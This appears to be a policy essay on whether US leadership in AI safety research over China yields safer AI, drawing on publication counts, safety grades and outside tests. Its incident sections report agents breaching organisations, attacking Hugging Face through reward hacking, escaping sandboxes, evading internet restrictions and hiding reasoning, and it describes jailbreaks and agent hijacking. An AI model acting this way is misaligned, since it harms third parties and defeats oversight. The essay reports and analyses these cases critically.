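Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. A safety paper by its London staff could count as British because they work in Britain, or as American if the software that assigns papers to countries matches their affiliation to Google.

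Whether Google's articles count as American or British matters far more for Britain's total than for America's. ETO lists Google as an American company with 363 safety articles. If all 363 were British and had no other American authors, the British total would rise by up to 15%, from 2,471 to 2,834. The American total would fall by only 3%, to 11,466, still four times the British one.

Labelling a paper from DeepMind's London team British or American doesn't show who controls the knowledge in it. Other British employers can hire the researchers when they leave, but DeepMind's American parent company, Alphabet, has the final say over which products use the team's method.

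American companies have done important research in China too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its researchers in Beijing, led by Kaiming He and funded by Microsoft, introduced deep residual networks in 2015. Developers everywhere now use this design, which lets them train neural networks with many more layers.

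### Researchers who move

Many of the researchers who produce America's AI research first studied in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) uses a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of those who worked at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. The sample covers AI in general, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of safety researchers.

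One hundred of the 675 had a first degree from China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because this is a sample of only 100 people, the true share of similar researchers who stayed could be from about 79% to 92%. Even 79% is high, given the visa restrictions and suspicion that Chinese scientists faced in those years.

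A few departures can still matter. Yang Zhilin took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, the university with the most safety articles in ETO's count, then returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. Of the other nine who moved to China, one also founded a start-up, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities.

The United States has been better at keeping Chinese researchers than at attracting new ones. Between the NeurIPS conferences of 2019 and 2022, the share of sampled authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% to nearly half. The share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang take this as a sign that more of China's best researchers are staying at home. By 2025, according to KrASIA, Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation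 among NeurIPS authors, ahead of Google. If a talented student in Beijing stays for a doctorate instead of going to Berkeley, her safety papers will add to China's count instead of America's.

### Papers that belong to both countries

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. They produced more than 46,000 in a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry*, which used ETO's data. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

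Research on bias, which counts as safety under ETO's broad definition, follows a different pattern. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 29 joint American–British papers, 17 American–Canadian, 14 American–German and only 13 American–Chinese. It also counted papers by the country of the first author, who usually did most of the work.

| Country | Papers with any author there | Papers with the first author there | Proportion |
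|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 389 | 337 | 87% |
| United Kingdom | 79 | 47 | 59% |
| China | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Germany | 60 | 39 | 65% |

Britain has more papers than China if any author counts, but slightly fewer if only the first author does. America leads by a wide margin on both counts. More than a third of the British papers had an American co-author, compared with about a fifth of the Chinese ones.

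Few recent AI papers have authors from both the US and China. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* found 141 among the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025, or 2.7%, compared with 134 of 4,497, or 3.0%, in 2024. If the same 2.7% applied to the 744 frontier safety papers at the three leading conferences in 2025, about 20 would be joint.

Those few joint papers may be unusually influential. The title of a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports* gives its main finding, *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. Collaboration may not be the cause, since strong researchers may find foreign partners more easily. Either way, both countries have access to a joint paper's findings, so those findings can't give either country an advantage over the other.

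### Does the ability lie with countries or companies?

Companies appear on many frontier safety papers but lead fewer. In the classification of conference papers from 2019 to 2026, Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if none of these papers overlap, they make up only about a tenth of the total. DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers. The classification's creators attributed slightly more to MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors (48), and to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46), but they warn that their method favoured non-commercial organisations such as Mila.

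Most of the newest papers come from outside the specialist field. Within the field, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is the dominant philanthropic funder. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with ten for the next, the Long-Term Future Fund.

Far fewer organizations can apply this research to frontier models than can produce it. Industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. A professor can publish a better way to monitor agents, but only a few companies can build it into the most capable agents.

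One American company may not know what another knows. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models, but no agreement followed. If Anthropic had a reliable method for controlling its models and kept it secret, OpenAI's models would be no safer. Even if the United States had the best alignment researchers in the world, its least careful developer could still lose control of its models.

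Chinese safety research is less closely tied to the companies that build models. Concordia's July 2026 report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The 2024 edition identified 11 groups. University papers make Chinese models safer only if developers use the results.

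### How one method reached China

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the most widely used alignment technique, and it shows how quickly a published method can spread. In RLHF, people choose the better of two outputs from a model. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

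Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments of which of two video clips showed better behavior. The method was therefore partly American and partly British. One of its inventors, Dario Amodei, later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, so the expertise also spread between American companies.

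In 2022 OpenAI showed that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. About 18 months later, Alibaba's technical report on its first Qwen models described the same steps: human comparisons, a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that model's scores. By May 2024, Chinese alignment research had moved beyond improving RLHF, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*.

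Unlike many safety methods, RLHF made chatbots more helpful and therefore easier to sell. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improves performance. Chinese developers would have wanted it even if they had no interest in safety. A monitoring system that makes an agent slower and more expensive may spread more slowly, even if its inventors describe it clearly.

There is some evidence that less profitable safety work also spreads between countries. In May 2026 a group of American and British AI experts and writers visited Chinese AI companies. One developer who trained agents told them that the main difficulty was stopping the agents from hacking websites. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that the developer's team had built its own safety framework but had also drawn on the work of METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models.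 The visitors met only a few people at each company, all of whom were trying to make a good impression, but that gave the developer little reason to credit an American organisation for part of the work.

Knowledge can cross borders through models as well as through papers. Stanford HAI notes that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, a model that Meta let anyone download. They could start from a working American system instead of reconstructing one from a written description.

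### What America learns from China

In February 2024 DeepSeek published a way to do the reinforcement-learning step with less computing power. The usual method needs an additional model to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, instead generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, adopted it for its Tülu models the following year. It is a general training method that can teach a model to do mathematics as readily as to refuse dangerous requests. Because RLHF depends on the same reinforcement-learning step, an American safety researcher can now run some experiments with less computing power because of a Chinese paper.

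American researchers also use Chinese models. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that, in the NeurIPS papers WIRED analysed, Llama was a key element of more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Qwen was part of more than 60 with American authors. Interpretability research in particular needs models whose inner workings anyone can examine.

Other examples are closer to loss of control. *AI Safety in China #26* covers Chinese security research on OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents, including a flaw that researchers disclosed and a patch. A patch protects anyone who installs it, in any country. In October 2026 Concordia AI published a brief on how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, in which agents earn rewards through loopholes instead of doing the task. American developers have the same problem and can read about DeepSeek's methods.

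### Published and secret research

Rivals can read published findings, and publication counts leave out secret ones, so a lead in publications is weak evidence that a country knows something its rivals don't.

A simple formula makes the problem clearer. Let P be all the useful safety research that anyone in the world has published. Let u be the fraction of it that a country's developers actually use, and S the useful knowledge they keep secret. Then:

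American advantage = (u for the US − u for China) × P + (S for the US − S for China)

The formula does not include the share of published research, P, that Americans wrote. Suppose P is 100 units. American developers use 70 of them and have secrets worth another 10 units, while Chinese developers use 50 and have secrets worth another 5. The American advantage is (70 − 50) + (10 − 5) = 25 units, whether Americans wrote 80 of the published units or 20.

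Secret knowledge may be becoming more important. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that most American frontier models are closed, with parts of their design kept secret, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their services in China. According to Fudan University, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40. The index covers more than safety, so it doesn't show how many safety findings companies withhold.

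Some safety findings should probably stay secret. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers need to know which details would be useful. Bucknall and colleagues warn that sharing such tests with a rival could reveal sensitive security information. A country could therefore have a large lead in this kind of testing without publishing many papers.

Secrets are hard to keep. Lingua Sinica describes Chinese technicians who built their models with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even though Anthropic's service is blocked in China. The American government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract capabilities from American systems, according to the Associated Press. China disputes American motives, saying the US wants a monopoly. A developer that trains its model on a safer model's answers may also copy some of that model's good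 behaviour, but it won't necessarily learn how its rival tested the safer model or what went wrong during development.

A country that leads in safety may also share some of its knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from preventing accidents, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans, so withholding the designs would have made them less safe.

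### Who can use a published finding?

The best reply to this argument is that a developer who can read a paper may still be unable to use it. Using it takes skilled staff, enough computing power, practical knowledge that papers leave out, and a reason to spend money on safety. If countries that publish more are also better at using published work, a publication lead is indirect evidence of a higher u.

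Skilled staff are unlikely to give the United States a lasting advantage over China. Tsinghua's place at the top of the NeurIPS list and the quick adoption of RLHF suggest that leading Chinese developers can understand and reproduce published methods. Smaller countries may find this harder, especially if their best researchers leave for San Francisco or Beijing.

Computing power is a more serious obstacle. Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories have limited access to leading chips for safety evaluation as well as for training and running models. How much this matters depends on the safety method. OpenAI's 2022 version of RLHF needed less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, so a chip shortage would hardly have stopped a rival from copying it. Newer models use far more reinforcement learning, and testing an agent on hundreds of thousands of long tasks takes a lot of computing.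 A developer short of chips may run fewer tests so that it can serve more customers.

Practical knowledge is harder to measure. A paper on RLHF may explain the algorithm without describing every failed attempt or how the company taught its raters to judge difficult answers. Researchers learn these things by working with people who already know them. The 87 Chinese-trained researchers who stayed at American institutions help the United States keep its advantage in this knowledge. Each one who leaves can take some of it to a rival, as can a researcher who moves from one American company to another.

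The clearest difference may be in how much developers want to use safety research. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any model release over the past year, according to Concordia's figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The other five may have tested their models without publishing the results, but all ten had access to the same published methods.

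Chan's explanation, in *China is scared of AI* (2026), is that Chinese companies have less computing power and expect slower progress, so they think AI is still a long way from the point where it might improve itself beyond human control. Developers who believe this would have little reason to pay for research on controlling a superhuman system, even if they had read everything published on the subject.

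The developers that Lingua Sinica's writer met had been trying to restrain their agents for months before regulators issued guidance, even as competition pushed their companies to release agents quickly. An agent that hacks other people's websites is a problem for the company that sells it, whatever its executives believe about superintelligence. As agents become more capable, Chinese developers will probably have more commercial reasons to use published safety research.

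Publication counts may be some evidence of how willing a country's developers are to apply safety research. Safety makes up a larger share of AI research in the United States than in China, which is consistent with greater American interest in the subject. But most of China's leading safety groups are at universities, and their interest is weak evidence of what Alibaba or Moonshot will do. A survey of what each developer tests, and which published methods it uses, would measure the difference more directly. It could also detect a change within months that would barely affect a six-year count of papers.

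## Do countries that publish more safety research build safer AI?

Leading American developers disclose more about safety than Chinese developers do, and their models resist misuse better in most outside tests. But American AI agents also caused the most serious publicly known incidents of 2026. It is hard to tell how much of either result comes from research, because developers in the two countries also differ in money, computing power, regulation and openness.

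### Published test results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found them for 31 models, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results available by launch.

SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, such as how often it refused dangerous requests. A general statement that a company had tested a model for safety didn't count. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, so the remaining 13 presumably had only a general statement. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

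SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, so the American figure would probably be higher, though still below 100%.

The percentage also depends on how many versions of each model a developer releases. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes safety tests of only the largest, it has results for one release in eight, even though it tested the version most likely to be dangerous. This may be why Concordia AI found recent safety results from five of China's ten leading developers while SemiAnalysis found them for so few releases. SemiAnalysis also included releases from as far back as 2021, when few companies anywhere published such tests.

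Chinese law gives developers little reason to publish. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They don't require developers to test more capable models more thoroughly or to publish risk assessments. The companies may have run many tests in private.

### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies in both countries. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the US grade scale from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). One area, "existential safety", covers preparation for extreme risks such as loss of control. Its four indicators are the company's strategy, monitoring of models that staff use internally, technical safety research and support for outside researchers.

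| Company | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in Britain) | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F |
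| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies score 1.78 on average, and the three Chinese companies score 0.74. But Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the difference between the national averages. Meta and xAI both got an F in planning for loss of control, as did every Chinese company.

The United States ranks first, China second and France third by both total number of safety papers and average score. With only three countries, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. France publishes more than three times as many safety papers per person as China, yet France's Mistral scored below all three Chinese companies.

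The existential safety grades are especially poor evidence that research makes companies safer, because publishing research is one of the things they measure. According to the Future of Life Institute, the three leaders had no explicit safety strategy and scored above the rest only because they had done more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers. The American lead in these grades is therefore largely a lead in research.

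A company's score also depends on how much it discloses, because the institute relied mostly on public information. The institute acknowledged that it can be hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to return the institute's survey. Some indicators cover voluntary schemes such as reporting to the G7, which doesn't include China. To reduce bias against Chinese companies, the institute gave the experts a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, so it may tend to grade every company harshly, but it has no obvious reason to favour one country.

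The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, and some of it is already out of date. For example, the experts marked Z.ai down for having no published safety framework, but in November its staff helped write one for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

Companies' grades for loss of control have barely moved, and the three leaders all had a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Safety's share of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences rose over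 the same period, so the growth in research was not enough to keep the promises in place.

### What outside testers found

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems, although the testers have their own interests. In September 2025 the American government's testing centre, CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It used a common jailbreak, a way of presenting a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

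CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents using the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents using American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software.

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". These political ties don't make the measurements wrong, but a tester's choice of questions can favour one side. DeepSeek's own results placed its V4 Pro model about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI (2026) estimated a gap of about eight months. CAISI's estimate is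 probably more reliable, because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that weren't public. Its evaluation covered only V4 Pro's capabilities, not its safeguards.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports better results for a Chinese model. Testers chose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each task, and none worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI had little reason to flatter Z.ai, so these results deserve more trust than ones that suit the US government. They also show that not all Chinese models resist hijacking poorly.

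GLM-5.2's other results were mixed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but none of ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

Part of this difference comes from how the developers release their models. CAISI tested the American models through their usual online services, which can include separate filters that block dangerous answers. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so any extra filters in Z.ai's service were not tested. The comparison is a fair measure of misuse risk, because criminals can also download the model and remove its built-in safeguards. It is a weaker measure of how well each developer aligned the model itself.

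In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure capability, so the result implies that those models would be more dangerous than Kimi K3 if their safeguards failed.

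Britain has less at stake than the United States in showing that American models are better, but it isn't neutral. UK AISI works with developers to improve their safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic help fund its Alignment Project. Even so, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But safeguards can improve quickly. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long with one model as with another from six months earlier.

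Concordia AI, in Beijing, monitors models from 15 leading developers worldwide. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families consistently scored above 80 for their safeguards, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia works closely with parts of the Chinese industry, and five of its staff wrote the November framework with three people from Z.ai. Any bias would therefore be more likely to favour Chinese developers, which makes its high scores for American models more convincing.

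China's government-backed testers have published less data useful for comparison. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low and nine as medium, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The academy left the names out of most of its reported results and tested no American models. It is a ministry's think tank, so it may be reluctant to embarrass Chinese companies.

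Most of these tests measure whether a person can get a model to help with something harmful, not whether the model stays within its limits when nobody is trying to misuse it. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, but it had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so a change in method might explain some of the increase.

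Honesty tests come closer to measuring loss of control, because a model that misleads people about what it is doing is harder to correct. In Concordia's first report, only four models scored above 80 on one such test, and 30% scored below 50. A developer can therefore do well at blocking dangerous requests without having solved dishonesty, the problem that matters most for keeping control.

### Agents that reached real systems

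In 2026 AI agents repeatedly acted on real systems without permission. The table lists six cases involving OpenAI or Anthropic models. The first comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Forkast reported the British tests, The Indian Express the Australian case, the Associated Press the case involving American government websites, and Press Trust of India the September case.

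| When | Developer | What happened | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Three models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. | Anthropic |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| July | Anthropic and OpenAI | During British government tests with safeguards switched off, agents created fake online identities and tried to get developers to approve malicious code. No real-world harm followed. | UK AISI |
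| Summer | OpenAI | Agents probed US government websites. | OpenAI |
| 2026 | OpenAI | An agent breached an Australian government health portal. | Australian government |
| 20 September | OpenAI | An agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. | OpenAI |

The Hugging Face attack began during a test of OpenAI agents' hacking skills. METR investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. This is an extreme form of reward hacking.

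By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding the model back until the model met the company's safety standards.

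The decision shows that OpenAI could find a serious fault before release and was willing to give up revenue, at least for a while. It also shows that OpenAI, one of the world's best-funded developers, had built a model it couldn't yet keep within its limits.

### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers have described similar behaviour on their own systems. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examined the technical papers they published in 2026. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early tests. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all described agents that looked for answers outside the test environment. DeepSeek gave the most detail and reported that its model had brought down internal systems.

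None of the papers reported an incident on another organisation's systems or an escape from a properly secured sandbox. Colville added that no outside tester had produced evidence of either. That claim is hard to reconcile with reports that Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at the British institute, unless the sandbox was faulty.

The papers also have gaps. Moonshot wrote about its difficulty in controlling Kimi K3 but didn't mention that the model tended to leave its sandbox to look for answers. Frontier Security, an American start-up, found this tendency in August when it tested the model in a badly configured sandbox. MiniMax openly described how its models gamed their rewards in mathematics but didn't discuss whether they had tried to leave a sandbox.

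In a September paper, the Chinese company Alibaba tested whether its Qwen3.8 and models from Z.ai and the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic would try to leave the sandbox for answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try, and Qwen3.8 tried too. Alibaba didn't measure how many attempts succeeded. It has a commercial interest in making a rival look worse than its own model, but not in making OpenAI and Anthropic look better than Z.ai.

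### Why incident counts can't rank countries

American developers have many more publicly known incidents than Chinese ones, but that doesn't mean their agents are less safe. The number of known incidents is the product of three things:

Known incidents = tasks that agents carry out × incidents per task × share of incidents that become public

Suppose one country's agents carry out 10 million tasks and cause one serious incident per million, and 80% of the incidents become public. Another country's agents carry out 2 million tasks and cause five serious incidents per million, but only 10% become public. Each country has ten incidents. The public knows of eight in the first country and one in the second, although the first country's agents cause one-fifth as many serious incidents per task.

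Capability affects the number of incidents per task. The joint British and American assessment included 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit flaws in the software behind a web browser. The most capable American models could run any code they chose in an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 could do so in none. If one of these American models and Kimi K3 each tried to break into a company, the American model would be more likely to succeed and cause an incident. The failed attempt might disregard human limits just as much, but probably nobody outside the developer would hear of it.

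Agents also differ in how much freedom they have. A chatbot that answers one question at a time can't attack a website by itself. According to METR, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack had about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A developer that runs fewer agents, or requires a person to approve each action, will have fewer incidents even if its models are no better aligned.

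Testing can cause incidents. The first three cases in the table happened during tests, two run by the developers and one by a government. A company that never tests whether its models can hack would have avoided those incidents, but it would not know what its models might do for a customer.

The countries probably differ most in disclosure. Neither American federal law nor China's 2025 rules generally require a developer to tell the public about an incident, according to Colville. Chinese developers must report serious incidents to the authorities, which can decide what to release. An American victim can also speak out, as Hugging Face did four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later removed it and said future findings would go through state databases.

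The United States has the most safety research and also the most known incidents, probably because its rich companies and universities produce more safety papers, more capable agents and more tests. This explains the incident counts better than the idea that safety research makes AI more dangerous. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that something other than the supposed cause affects the result. Confounding also affects results that make the United States look good. A company with more money can afford both a safety research team and better filters, and the research may have contributed little to the filters.

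A tester could compare models more fairly by giving those of similar capability the same tasks and permissions, then counting how often each tried to exceed its limits. GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older, would be a reasonable pair because CAISI judged them about equally capable overall. Including failed attempts, as Alibaba did, would keep a model from looking safer only because it was worse at hacking. The tester would also need to publish every result, whichever country it favoured.

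### Are American developers better at alignment?

The evidence modestly supports the claim that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are safer than Chinese ones. Concordia's scores and Alibaba's comparison favour them even though both testers are Chinese. CAISI's results also favour them on misuse, with exceptions such as GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks. But only Alibaba's comparison directly measured models' attempts to escape restrictions, so the evidence for an American advantage is much stronger on blocking harmful requests than on alignment.

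The claim is weaker for the United States as a whole. xAI can hire from the same universities as Anthropic and read the same papers, yet it scored lower than two Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. National research output can't explain a difference between two companies in the same country. Differences in their managers' priorities are a more likely explanation, and a company can change its priorities without publishing anything.

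David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, gave a similar explanation when he resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that the leading companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that the solution had to include a change of culture. One employee's account can't establish how a company works, but Robinson knew the research well, and his main complaint wasn't a lack of it.

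### Are they good enough to keep control?

The same evidence counts against the absolute claim. Between March and June 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using non-public information from the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. This is weaker than finding that a rogue deployment had happened or would be hard to stop. But METR could not rule out the beginnings of a loss of control, even though these companies include the best-rated developers in the leading country.

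The July attack was a practical test of whether a developer would notice its own agents misbehaving. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A developer can't correct an agent's behaviour until it knows about it. The agents did limited damage, but a week's delay could matter a great deal with a more capable system.

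OpenAI has since cut its training systems off from the live internet and extended its monitoring to all internal use of models with tools. It also has its strongest models attack these barriers so its engineers can find weaknesses first. Explaining the changes, OpenAI wrote that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The barriers may work well for current models. But a developer that relies on them is trying to control its models without having solved alignment, and it has to give them more access when customers start using them.

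Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have also questioned whether their most advanced unreleased models can be released safely. Some of those models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning, according to anonymous sources in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Outsiders can't check these reports, but if the reports are accurate, monitoring will become less reliable as models improve, because developers partly depend on reading a model's reasoning to find out what it is going to do.

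None of the known incidents was a lasting loss of control, and people stopped the agents once they found out what was happening. American developers can therefore still correct today's models, though they sometimes do so late. Chinese developers may be able to do the same, but they have published too little for outsiders to judge. Neither country's record shows that it could control a system much better than today's at hiding what it was doing.

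## Is a research lead enough reason to go it alone?

A lead in safety research is not enough reason for a country to go it alone. The main published arguments for relying on a national lead concern capability, meaning better models and more computing power than China, rather than safety research. Proponents think a capability lead would give developers time to make their systems safe, and most still expect to need an agreement with China eventually.

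### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments about time in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very quickly. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of this process, or move much of their computing power from improving models to aligning them. He argues that American developers could use part of a two-year lead over China to do this, but that with a lead of only two months they would be too afraid of losing to slow down.

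Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without careful testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also matters who has a dangerous capability first. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners before any wider release, and reports that Firefox then fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to exploit those flaws before anyone fixed them. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful, noting that only three of the leading 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025. But Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from the restrictions it recommends.

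The argument about bargaining power comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led American policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit, he put China eight months behind the United States. He argued that China wouldn't accept limits on its AI while it thought it could close that gap. If tighter export controls widened the gap to 18 or 24 months, China would have more to fear from American AI and more reason to accept limits on both sides. McGuire therefore recommended limiting the talks to safety while putting "maximum pressure" on China's supply of chips.

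None of these arguments depends on counting safety papers. Aschenbrenner remarked that China published more AI papers than the United States but didn't seem to have driven any of the key recent breakthroughs. McGuire argued from chip production, estimating that China would produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, credited export controls with much of the American lead and wrote that an army three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

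A research lead can't replace a capability lead in these arguments. Canada publishes about as much safety research per person as the United States, but it has no frontier developers, so it can't give the world more time by slowing them down. Safety research affects how well developers use that time. A country that was two years ahead but had nobody working on alignment would waste those years, unless its developers used other countries' research.

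### How much should a research lead change anyone's mind?

Because some country always leads the count, a research lead reveals little about control. An example with invented probabilities shows how little.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the leading country can keep control of advanced AI by itself. They also think that the country would lead in safety research 80% of the time if it could keep control, and 75% of the time if it couldn't. After learning that it does lead, they should put the chance of control at:

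(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75) = 0.16 ÷ 0.76 = 21%

The lead has raised their estimate by one percentage point. It says more about the relative claim, that the country is better at alignment than its rivals. Suppose the person starts at 50% on that claim, and expects to see a research lead 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The new estimate is:

(0.50 × 0.80) ÷ (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.40) = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 67%

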